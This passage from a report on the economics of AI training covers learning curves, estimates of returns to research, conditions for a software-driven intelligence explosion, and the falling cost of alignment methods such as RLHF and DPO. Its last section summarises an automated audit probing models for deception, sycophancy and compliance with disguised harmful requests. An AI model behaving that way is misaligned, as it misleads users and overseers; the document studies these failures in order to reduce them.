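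In both experiments the agents started from a program that people had already tuned heavily, so repetition might achieve more with a new design. Newer agents also do better. In a later test by Prime Intellect, in which the agents had no internet access, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 performed far better than other models, though none of the agents produced a fundamentally new method.

People can train models repeatedly and still miss problems. Human contestants ran the speedrun program repeatedly for months without noticing that it ignored one of its own settings. An AI system called Station discovered the problem.

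Some of what contestants learned carries over to larger models. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the speedrun program to a model with 350 million parameters, nearly three times the usual size. On his first attempt, training took 29.3 minutes, compared with 5.8 hours for the standard program. This was a 12-fold gain, compared with 15-fold for the small model at that point. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an October 2024 version cut the cost from $576 to $233, a 2.5-fold gain, when the gain for the small model was between 3.4-fold and 3.8-fold. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models such as Kimi K2, but Jordan expects that some of the other tricks won't scale.

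### When a run is both product and experiment

Developers rarely train the same model twice, because they can copy a finished model at almost no cost. Unlike an aircraft plant, which could build another B-17 without testing anything new, a developer therefore tends to make changes in each new run and learns from the result whether they worked. DeepSeek-V2, for example, was both a product and a full-scale test of the design that DeepSeek reused in V3.

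The two-factor learning curve, which separates the effect of research from that of experience, is hard to apply to AI training because the same run can count as both. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on a model it releases and $80 million on exploratory runs. An analyst could count the $20 million as experience and the $80 million as research. But the released model also produced information, so research could be $100 million. The exploratory runs also gave engineers practice, so experience could be $100 million too. If spending on released models and exploratory runs grows at the same rate, all these ways of counting fit past data equally well, but the share of the savings credited to research depends on which one the analyst chooses.

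The distinction is still useful for individual savings, because we can ask whether each would have appeared if the developer had only repeated its old recipe. Faster restarts and familiarity with the code probably would have, at least in part, but the savings from the Muon optimizer would not.

Anyone with eight H100s can download the speedrun's current program and get nearly all of its gain on the first run, even with no experience of training models. Willison quotes Karpathy as saying that nanochat took many of its improvements from the speedrun. A written description is harder to use than finished code. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave AI agents detailed hints about past speedrun records, but the agents of the time struggled to reproduce the improvements.

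The lessons developers can learn only at full size are probably the hardest to buy or copy. Developers can use small experiments to check that an optimizer works, but not to find out how a cluster of 16,384 chips will fail. They learn that while training a model they wanted anyway, so it is the closest thing in AI training to pure production experience.

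## Research effort, experience and time fitted to the same AI record

Tracing savings one at a time shows where some of them came from, but not how much cheaper training gets when developers do more research. To estimate that, researchers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data, including data on software:

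> growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, so the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is proportional to 1/A. R is research effort in a given year, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is also 0.5, the same researchers make progress half as fast once efficiency has quadrupled.

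### From research effort to a learning curve

The growth rate of A is (dA/dt) ÷ A, so multiplying both sides by A^β gives

> A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × R^λ

Integrating from the start of the record gives

> A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β × θ × (total of R^λ up to time t)

If λ is 1, the total is simply cumulative research. Once efficiency has risen far enough, the starting level hardly matters, and

> compute needed ≈ constant × (cumulative research)^(−1/β)

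This is Wright's equation with cumulative research in place of cumulative output. If λ isn't 1 but research grows at a steady rate, the exponent becomes −λ/β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. When r is 1, each doubling of cumulative research halves the compute needed, a learning rate of 50%.

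An equation for research therefore has the same form as one for learning from practice in a factory. An analyst could replace R with chip-hours or finished training runs and get an equally good fit, as long as the replacement had also grown steadily.

### One record, three explanations

Suppose efficiency rises 2.7-fold a year (0.99 in natural log terms), training compute grows 5-fold, and research staff grow 2.4-fold (0.86 in natural log terms). These rates are illustrative because they come from different periods. The efficiency estimate from Ho and colleagues covers 2012 to 2023, while Epoch AI's compute figure starts in 2020. Tadepalli's staff figure is based on headcounts at OpenAI and other developers, and mostly starts in late 2022.

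Dividing 0.99 by ln 5, or 1.61, gives an exponent of 0.615 for cumulative compute. Dividing 0.99 by 0.86 gives an exponent of 1.15 for cumulative staff effort. An analyst could also attribute the whole gain to the passage of time. The three explanations fit the past equally well, but they make different predictions if an input stops growing:

| Explanation | Fall in compute needed | Gain next year if yearly compute stops growing | Gain next year if staff numbers stop growing |
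|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compute | 35% per doubling | 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Cumulative staff effort | 55% per doubling | 2.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Time | 63% a year | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold |

After compute has been growing 5-fold a year for years, the cumulative total is 1.25 times the latest year's compute. Another year at the same level raises it from 1.25 to 2.25, a factor of 1.8, and 1.8^0.615 gives the 1.4. Five years of flat compute would bring a total gain of 2.7-fold if cumulative compute drives efficiency, and about 140-fold if time does.

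A combination of explanations can also fit the record. For example, exponents of 0.2 for compute and 0.4 for staff, with a time trend of 0.32 a year, together give 0.99. Cumulative compute reflects both experience and research, since it includes finished models and experiments.

Even a long record can contain little information for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues examine 67 years of US productivity and research data from Bloom and colleagues, in which the two series have a correlation of 0.974. This correlation multiplies the effective number of observations for separating λ and β by 1 − 0.974², reducing it from 67 to about three. The ratio r is easier to estimate, at about 0.25, but only if one assumes that research affects productivity. Without that assumption, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort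 has no effect. They add that in practice, perhaps no available measure of research effort improves the fit.

Knowing r alone is enough to predict what happens if research keeps growing steadily, but not what happens after a sudden change. For example, r is 1 whether the exponents λ and β are both 1 or both 0.25. If a company doubled its staff overnight, its progress would at first be twice as fast in the first case but only 19% faster in the second.

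### Estimates of the returns to research

When efficiency and research both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research. Most estimates for software use this ratio or a statistical model that allows for random ups and downs.

Erdil and colleagues' most detailed data are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They convert its gains in Elo, the chess rating system, into the reduction in computation that would keep its playing strength constant. A gain of about 100 Elo points is equivalent to halving the computation. They estimate r at 0.83 for Stockfish. They also estimate r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of software: SAT solvers, which look for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints. They had few data points for these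 four, so those estimates depend partly on what they assumed before looking at the data.

Ho and Whitfill published AI-specific estimates in 2025. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Tadepalli gives the intervals for two of them and adds a new estimate of 1.07.

| Estimate | Data | Returns to research | Interval |
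|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | | 0.25–3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
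| Tadepalli | Four efficiency estimates and staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The intervals for Stockfish and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and the other four from Erdil and colleagues are 90% intervals.

Tadepalli's 1.07 is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by staff growth of 0.86. The efficiency figure is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to 1.17 a year, which Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of running models. The other half is split equally among 0.99 for the pre-training of language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for the few improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. The 0.09 comes from an earlier version of their work, but the revised version gives almost the same figure.

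Suppose AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the research they can do. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates without any new chips or people; if r is below 1, progress slows down. Tadepalli calls the accelerating case a software-driven intelligence explosion and says it also requires AI systems to take over research tasks fast enough that the tasks left to people don't hold up the rest. The estimated return for this second condition is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, but its interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as the probability of such an explosion.

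### Why the efficiency rate matters most, and when it doesn't

In those simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. This is mostly because Tadepalli gives efficiency growth a wider range (0.42 to 2.02 a year, almost a factor of 5) than research growth (0.64 to 1.15, less than a factor of 2). Since r is efficiency growth divided by research growth, with these ranges efficiency growth accounts for about 85% of the variance in the logarithm of r. Both conditions hold in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

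This ranking depends on whose research is counted. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 in logarithmic terms, which would make r 4.4 instead of 1.07. If the simulations allowed for such slow growth, research effort could easily become the larger source of uncertainty.

Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem for chess, where an analyst could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone working on programs that play games. In a new field, the narrower group starts small and often grows much faster, which lowers the estimated returns. The wider group may suit AI better, because developers use published ideas from universities and competitors. But much of that work may contribute nothing to the efficiency of frontier models.

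Causes other than research inflate r, just as they inflate a learning rate. If a third of the 0.92 growth rate came from larger training runs, which make some inventions more valuable, r would be 0.71 instead of 1.07. If time alone explained the gains, dividing the growth rates would still give 1.07, even though research had no effect.

### Experiments need chips too

Counting only staff leaves out an expensive input, the compute that developers use for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine the inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending:

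> growth of research effort = Σ (share of spending × growth of the input)

A company that spends its budget well gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each input. If compute takes two thirds of the budget, 1% more compute should raise research effort by about 0.67%. If the company spends badly, its budget shares reflect only what it believes each input is worth.

Tadepalli reports a calculation of this kind by Ho and Whitfill. Compute makes up about two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, or 1.3 in logarithmic terms, while staff grow by 0.85:

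> 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

With research effort growing by 1.15 a year, Tadepalli's estimate of r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. It may need to fall further if the 3.7 refers to dollars, because each dollar buys more operations over time, so the number of operations has grown faster than spending. Adding Epoch AI's figure of a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar would lower r to about 0.65.

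These weights work for gradual changes, but after a large change in one input, progress depends on how well another input can replace it. If researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments, efficiency can keep rising while compute stays flat. But if every idea needs a large test run, extra researchers will soon be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages:

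> ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back progress. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use six times as much compute per worker.

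They then replaced research compute as an input with the number of full-size experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. They did this because a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. If the price of an operation falls by 30% while training runs grow 5-fold, for example, a full-size experiment costs 3.5 times as much. With experiments as the input, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

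The two results support opposite forecasts, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute that year, although the two sources may define training differently. The assumption also keeps the number of full-size experiments constant in Whitfill and Wu's data. They acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong for this reason.

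The evidence for substitution is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but one that calculates the price of compute differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1. Another uses only data from 2020 onward and gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so σ could be on either side of 1.

### What if compute growth slows?

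Forecasts depend heavily on how important experiment compute is to algorithmic research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that it is the only input. Efficiency then grows at r times the growth rate of experiment compute, after an adjustment period that they expect to last only months at current growth rates. They also assume that companies split their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, so halving the growth rate of total compute would halve the growth rate of efficiency.

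They apply this to METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. Their forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in 2029 on the old trend, but the slowdown delays this to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

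Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This supports the assumed link between compute and capability, but it doesn't show whether experiment compute is what improves algorithms, and the delay depends heavily on that.

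Suppose instead that compute has a weight of two thirds and staff a weight of one third, and that efficiency has been rising 2.7-fold a year. If compute's growth rate halves but staff numbers keep growing as before, efficiency rises 1.9-fold a year. It would rise 1.6-fold if compute were the only input, and 2.7-fold if progress depended only on time. An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues makes the same point algebraically. They think it plausible that a company short of money for chips would also hire more slowly, and then the original forecast would hold.

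Recent data also cast doubt on the steady growth the forecast relies on. Tadepalli cites METR's updated figures, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 but every 131 days since 2023. For Whitfill and colleagues' model to explain this speedup, compute would also have to grow about 50% faster, yet their own reconstruction of OpenAI's compute shows roughly steady growth. A better way of using compute to extend the time horizon, such as training models to reason, could explain the difference, but the model doesn't allow for one.

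### What developers could publish

Most of these disagreements persist because developers keep the relevant figures private. Cunningham and colleagues list what is known about each quantity and what companies could disclose:

| Quantity | What outsiders have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | Estimates of 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models released since 2024 |
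| Staff | Total headcount, growing 2- to 3-fold a year | Separate figures for researchers and engineers |
| Experiment compute | Its share of compute at a few companies | Its share of all research spending, over time |
| Compute for AI systems that do research | Almost nothing | Spending on it, over time |
| Total research spending | Compute spending at several companies | Yearly totals and an index of input prices |

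Cunningham and colleagues lack the spending shares, so they assume that research effort grows 3-fold a year. They use the same rate for efficiency, which makes their r exactly 1. Because this result comes from using the same rough number twice, it shouldn't count as another measurement near Tadepalli's 1.07. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, the highest figure in their list, r would be 2.1.

A yearly total for research spending would give a second measure of effort growth, equal to spending growth minus input price growth. Suppose spending triples, which is growth of 1.10 in logarithmic terms. If two thirds of it goes to compute that gets 30% cheaper and the rest to staff whose pay rises 10%, input prices fall by about 0.21 on average. Research effort has then grown by 1.31 rather than 1.10. If efficiency grows by 0.99, correcting for prices lowers r from 0.90 to 0.76.

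### When AI systems do part of the research

AI systems that write code and run experiments add research effort that doesn't appear in a headcount. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been below 1% at the start, so analyses of older data can safely ignore it, but perhaps not analyses of newer data.

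Ignoring the work AI systems do will make research look more productive than it is. Suppose the true r is 1.07 and staff grow by 0.86 in a year, while AI systems go from doing almost nothing to adding half as much work as the whole staff. Total effort grows by 0.86 + ln 1.5 = 1.27. If efficiency keeps pace, it grows by 1.35, and an analyst who divides that by staff growth will find an r of almost 1.6. AI systems also become more useful partly because of earlier gains in efficiency, so research lowers the cost of AI and cheaper AI increases research, which is another case of reverse causation.

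Cunningham and colleagues write the feedback as a product of three numbers:

> r × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency)

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. The third number is estimated at 6.5, with capability measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. If r is 1, acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%.

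For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a 4-fold gain in productivity from AI. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this gain is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They consider the 4-fold figure an overestimate and conclude that progress probably doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, though AI's effect on research is growing.

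This conclusion is sensitive to r. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the required gain falls from 15% to about 8% per point, and the survey result would exceed it. If r is 0.80, the required gain rises to 19%. Measuring AI's contribution directly would help more than refining the equation. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check which tasks are holding progress back.

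### Chip export controls as a natural experiment

Chip export controls could help separate the three explanations, as wartime orders helped separate experience from time in factories. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A researcher could compare how efficiency growth changed at Chinese and American developers after the restrictions began.

Suppose the controls cut the yearly growth of a developer's compute from 5-fold to 2.5-fold. Once cumulative compute was also growing at the slower rate, efficiency would rise 1.8-fold a year if compute drives progress, but still 2.7-fold if staff effort or time does. After two years, the total gain would be roughly 3-fold in the first case and 7-fold in the second, a difference large enough to notice even with the crude efficiency estimates that exist.

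The export controls may have affected much besides the number of chips, or reduced that number less than intended. Companies could stockpile chips before the rules took effect, rent them abroad or buy versions designed to comply with the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a modified H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If a researcher doesn't know how much compute a developer lost, continued progress could mean either that compute matters little or that the developer found enough of it. The H800 also has slower links between chips, so part of DeepSeek's engineering may have gone into restoring chip utilization that other developers never lost.

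Scarcity also gives developers a reason to change what they research. A company that can't buy more chips may move its best engineers to saving compute, and its efficiency could rise faster because of the controls. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, in AI research generally, developers have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected to have more compute, and that a lasting shortage might lead them to find algorithms for smaller runs. A researcher who saw efficiency improve under the controls could mistake the effect of this change for proof that compute had never mattered.

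Spillovers also complicate the comparison between Chinese and American developers. Chinese developers can read American papers and train on the outputs of American models, so their efficiency depends partly on compute used elsewhere. American developers in turn benefit from methods published by Chinese developers, which makes them less useful as a control group. ChatGPT also appeared within two months of the first restrictions, and companies in both countries rushed to hire staff and raise money. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of that boom with those of the restrictions.

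Smaller disruptions might provide cleaner evidence. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Neighbors' objections probably don't depend on how good the developer's algorithms are. But the developer may be able to rent chips elsewhere, so a canceled project shows the effect of less compute only if the developer's research teams end up with less.

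In a related approach, Whitfill and Wu used differences in local wages to isolate changes in the relative price of compute, because local wages affect what a company pays its staff but probably not how AI research works. The estimates still conflicted, with a σ of 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for full-size experiments. For full-size experiments, local wages were also a rather weak predictor of the relative price once the size of training runs was taken into account.

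A developer could learn more by experimenting on its own research teams. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then comparing their progress. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected 10% more progress from doubling either input alone but 80% more from doubling both, researchers and compute would be strong complements. The answers would be opinions, but managers already act on such opinions when they divide a budget between salaries and chips.

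## The cost of training a model to be aligned

Research and experience can make alignment training cheaper, as they do pre-training. General-purpose models also lower the cost, because they can now do work that developers used to pay people to do. The best-documented baseline is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer.

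### What each step of human feedback costs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. For a second dataset of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently because four ranked answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, although pairs from the same ranking contain overlapping information.

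OpenAI then trained a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to predict the contractors' choices:

> probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even a very good reward model will often mispredict an individual choice.

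In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that nobody had labeled, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the model to increase

> score − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, and p_old is the probability it gave before this step. The second term penalizes the model for drifting toward strange answers that happen to score well, and β sets the size of the penalty.

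*Large Language Models* (2026) puts the compute at 4.9 petaflop/s-days for fine-tuning on demonstrations and 60 for PPO. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) Together, these two steps added 1.8% to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pre-train GPT-3. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) calculates about 0.03 petaflop/s-days for the reward model, counting one answer per prompt. Counting four to nine answers gives 0.1 to 0.3.

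These figures leave out the contractors. Suppose each prompt took 10 minutes of work at $30 an hour, or $5, and that OpenAI could rent recent chips at $2 an hour. Epoch AI assumes utilization of 15% to 35% for fine-tuning but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, because chips are less well used when a model is generating text. The steps would then cost:

| Step | Human labor | Compute |
|---|---|---|
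| Demonstrations and fine-tuning | $65,000 | $700–1,600 |
| Rankings | $165,000 | Small |
| Reward model | None | Under $100 |
| Optimization with PPO | None | $15,000–58,000 |

On these assumptions, labor costs almost four times as much as compute even at the top of the compute range. Chips were less cost-effective in 2022, so compute was probably a larger share of what OpenAI actually paid. But a developer repeating the work today would save the most by using fewer human labels.

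### How much of post-training is alignment?

InstructGPT's small share of extra compute was typical until developers began training models to reason, around September 2024. Before then, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, which gave developers a strong reason to use more compute for post-training.

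Post-training's share of DeepSeek's training costs grew quickly. It made up about 0.2% of the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, excluding the cost of the R1 models that V3 learned from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model whose post-training used more compute than the pre-training of its base model.

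Most of this growth seems to have gone toward capability. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent work, then used their outputs to train V3.2. Cursor aimed to improve coding. Further growth may also be worthwhile. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

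Outsiders can't tell how much of the total cost goes to alignment. DeepSeek, for example, combines training for reasoning, agent work and alignment in a single stage. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) asks researchers to report how they divide compute between generating answers, updating the model and evaluating rewards. That breakdown would help with other questions about cost, but it wouldn't separate alignment from capability, because training for either one involves all three activities.

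The share of training data that concerns safety gives a rough idea of how much of post-training goes to alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used the Olmo 3 team's fine-tuning mixture, in which 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations (7%) concern safety. In the paper's next training stage, 26,000 of 270,000 preference pairs (about 10%) did. If alignment also took 7% of post-training compute, and post-training used 10% as much compute as pre-training, alignment would use 0.7% as much compute as pre-training, less than InstructGPT's 1.8%.

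That comparison is unfair to InstructGPT, though, because its 1.8% also covers training the model to be useful. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

### Replacing human labels with AI labels and written principles

With AI feedback, a model compares two answers and picks the better one, and developers train on its choices as they would on human choices. If a comparison takes 1,000 tokens, it costs 0.15 cents at $1.50 per million tokens, the price that *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports for an older OpenAI model. A human ranking that costs $5 and yields 36 pairs costs about 14 cents per pair, about 90 times as much. The actual gap depends on how well the model needs to judge answers, since the best models cost more per token and may use more tokens to reason before choosing.

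AI feedback also moves part of the cost from labor to compute. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 6 operations per parameter for each token of ordinary training. Reinforcement learning adds 2 to generate the token and 2 more if a copy of the earlier model computes its probability, for a total of 10. If a judge of the same size reads every answer and writes a critique half as long, the total rises to 13, so the feedback increases the run's compute by 30%.

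Written principles reduce the human work further. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of principles. Developers train it on the revisions, then have a model choose the better answer in each pair using the same principles. In that work, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In DeepSeek-V3.2's training for general tasks, a model similarly grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt.

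Principles are especially useful when a developer changes how it wants a model to behave. Existing human rankings reflect the old policy, and repeating InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would cost $165,000 at $5 each. With written principles, the developer edits the text and runs the judge again. At 5,000 tokens per prompt and the same price of $1.50 per million tokens, relabeling 33,000 prompts costs about $250, or $2,500 with a judge ten times as expensive.

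The saving from AI feedback comes mainly from better general models. Researchers had to invent the procedure, but the quality of the labels depends on the model that produces them. Developers originally paid to improve these models for other reasons, so alignment training benefits at almost no extra cost. The labels also get cheaper as a model of a given quality gets cheaper to run, even without further alignment research.

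Research can then make the labelers more efficient. SeDi-Instruct used ChatGPT to write training instructions and loosened a filter that discarded instructions too similar to earlier ones. Collecting 10,000 usable instructions took 36% fewer calls to ChatGPT, which cut the cost 1.6-fold, and the model trained on them was also more accurate.

Production experience also supplied prompts. OpenAI's contractors had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT models because customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3. Once customers began trying those early models, their requests became the main source of prompts. OpenAI received these requests simply by offering the product, although it had to remove duplicates and personal details.

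None of this shows that AI labels are as good as human ones. Suppose people choose the better answer 73% of the time and make independent mistakes. A majority of five people will be right 87% of the time. Five copies of one AI judge tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra four add little. A developer who switches to AI labels may therefore need to spend some of the savings on people who look for the judge's consistent mistakes.

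### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the quantity PPO tries to increase has a known best solution. The ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

> p_old × e^(score/β)

Solving this for the score gives

> score = β × ln(p_new ÷ p_old) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

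The last term cancels when two answers are compared. Putting the rest into the reward model's equation gives

> probability that a labeler prefers A to B = σ(β × [ln(p_new(A) ÷ p_old(A)) − ln(p_new(B) ÷ p_old(B))])

This equation contains only probabilities that the language model can compute, so developers can train the model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. They don't need to train a reward model or have the language model generate new answers during training.

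DPO removes the reward model, but this saves very little compute because the reward model was a tiny part of InstructGPT's training cost. By the count above, DPO takes 8 operations per parameter per token, compared with 10 for reinforcement learning, because it skips generation. The larger saving may come from higher chip utilization. If DPO uses chips as well as ordinary fine-tuning does, at the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, each operation costs half as much as in reinforcement learning. Together, these differences would make DPO about 2.5 times cheaper per token. DPO is also simpler to set up, which saves engineers' time.

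DPO still needs comparisons. In the table above, it would reduce the compute cost, which is at most $58,000, but not the $230,000 labor cost, so it saves the most when combined with AI labels.

The original tests suggest that developers didn't have to give up quality to use DPO instead of PPO. *Large Language Models* reports that, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's answers won about 61% of the time on a summarization task, compared with 57% for PPO's. But the tests covered models with at most 6 billion parameters, and a four-point lead on one task is weak evidence about much larger models.

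DPO is the saving in alignment training that is easiest to credit to targeted research. Its derivation would have worked equally well for GPT-3, and it didn't require a better labeler or experience with large training runs.

DPO has not replaced reinforcement learning at the frontier. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generates several answers to each question, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. An answer that scores 0.9 in a group averaging 0.6 counts as 0.3 better than expected. PPO needs an additional network to estimate the expected score, and GRPO saves the cost of training it. Generating fresh answers is probably worth the expense for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the results, so developers may choose a method that suits capability training and use it for alignment too.

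### How few examples are enough?

Smaller datasets save money whoever writes the labels. In 2021, before InstructGPT, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned language models on a small set of examples chosen to teach particular values. But datasets didn't steadily shrink after that. InstructGPT's rankings produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparison pairs. Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons in 2023, and Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about 300,000 preference pairs.

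*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one contained about 2,400 examples drawn from simple templates and public datasets.

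The results come from Petri, a tool that automatically puts a model through difficult conversations and scores its behavior. The audit covered ten failures, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Training on the best dataset closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

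The dataset is 125 times smaller than Tülu 3's and almost 600 times smaller than Llama 2-Chat's, but these ratios overstate how much less data alignment needed. Anthropic had already given the checkpoint some supervised training on alignment-related data, which isn't counted in the 2,400 examples. Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat also started from different models, and their data taught general helpfulness as well. It would be fairer to compare the dataset with the data Anthropic used to turn the same checkpoint into the released version, but Chen and colleagues don't report how much that was.

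Chen and colleagues stress that they trained against and measured only ten failures, so the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. Anthropic's full training has to deal with problems the audit didn't cover. Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the best of 50 attempts will look a little better than it is. The test also didn't show whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that many developers now use.

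A developer needs the 2,400 examples to apply the recipe once someone has found it. Finding it required training and auditing a large model dozens of times, so a developer who had to repeat the search for every new model would save much less than you would expect from the number of examples.

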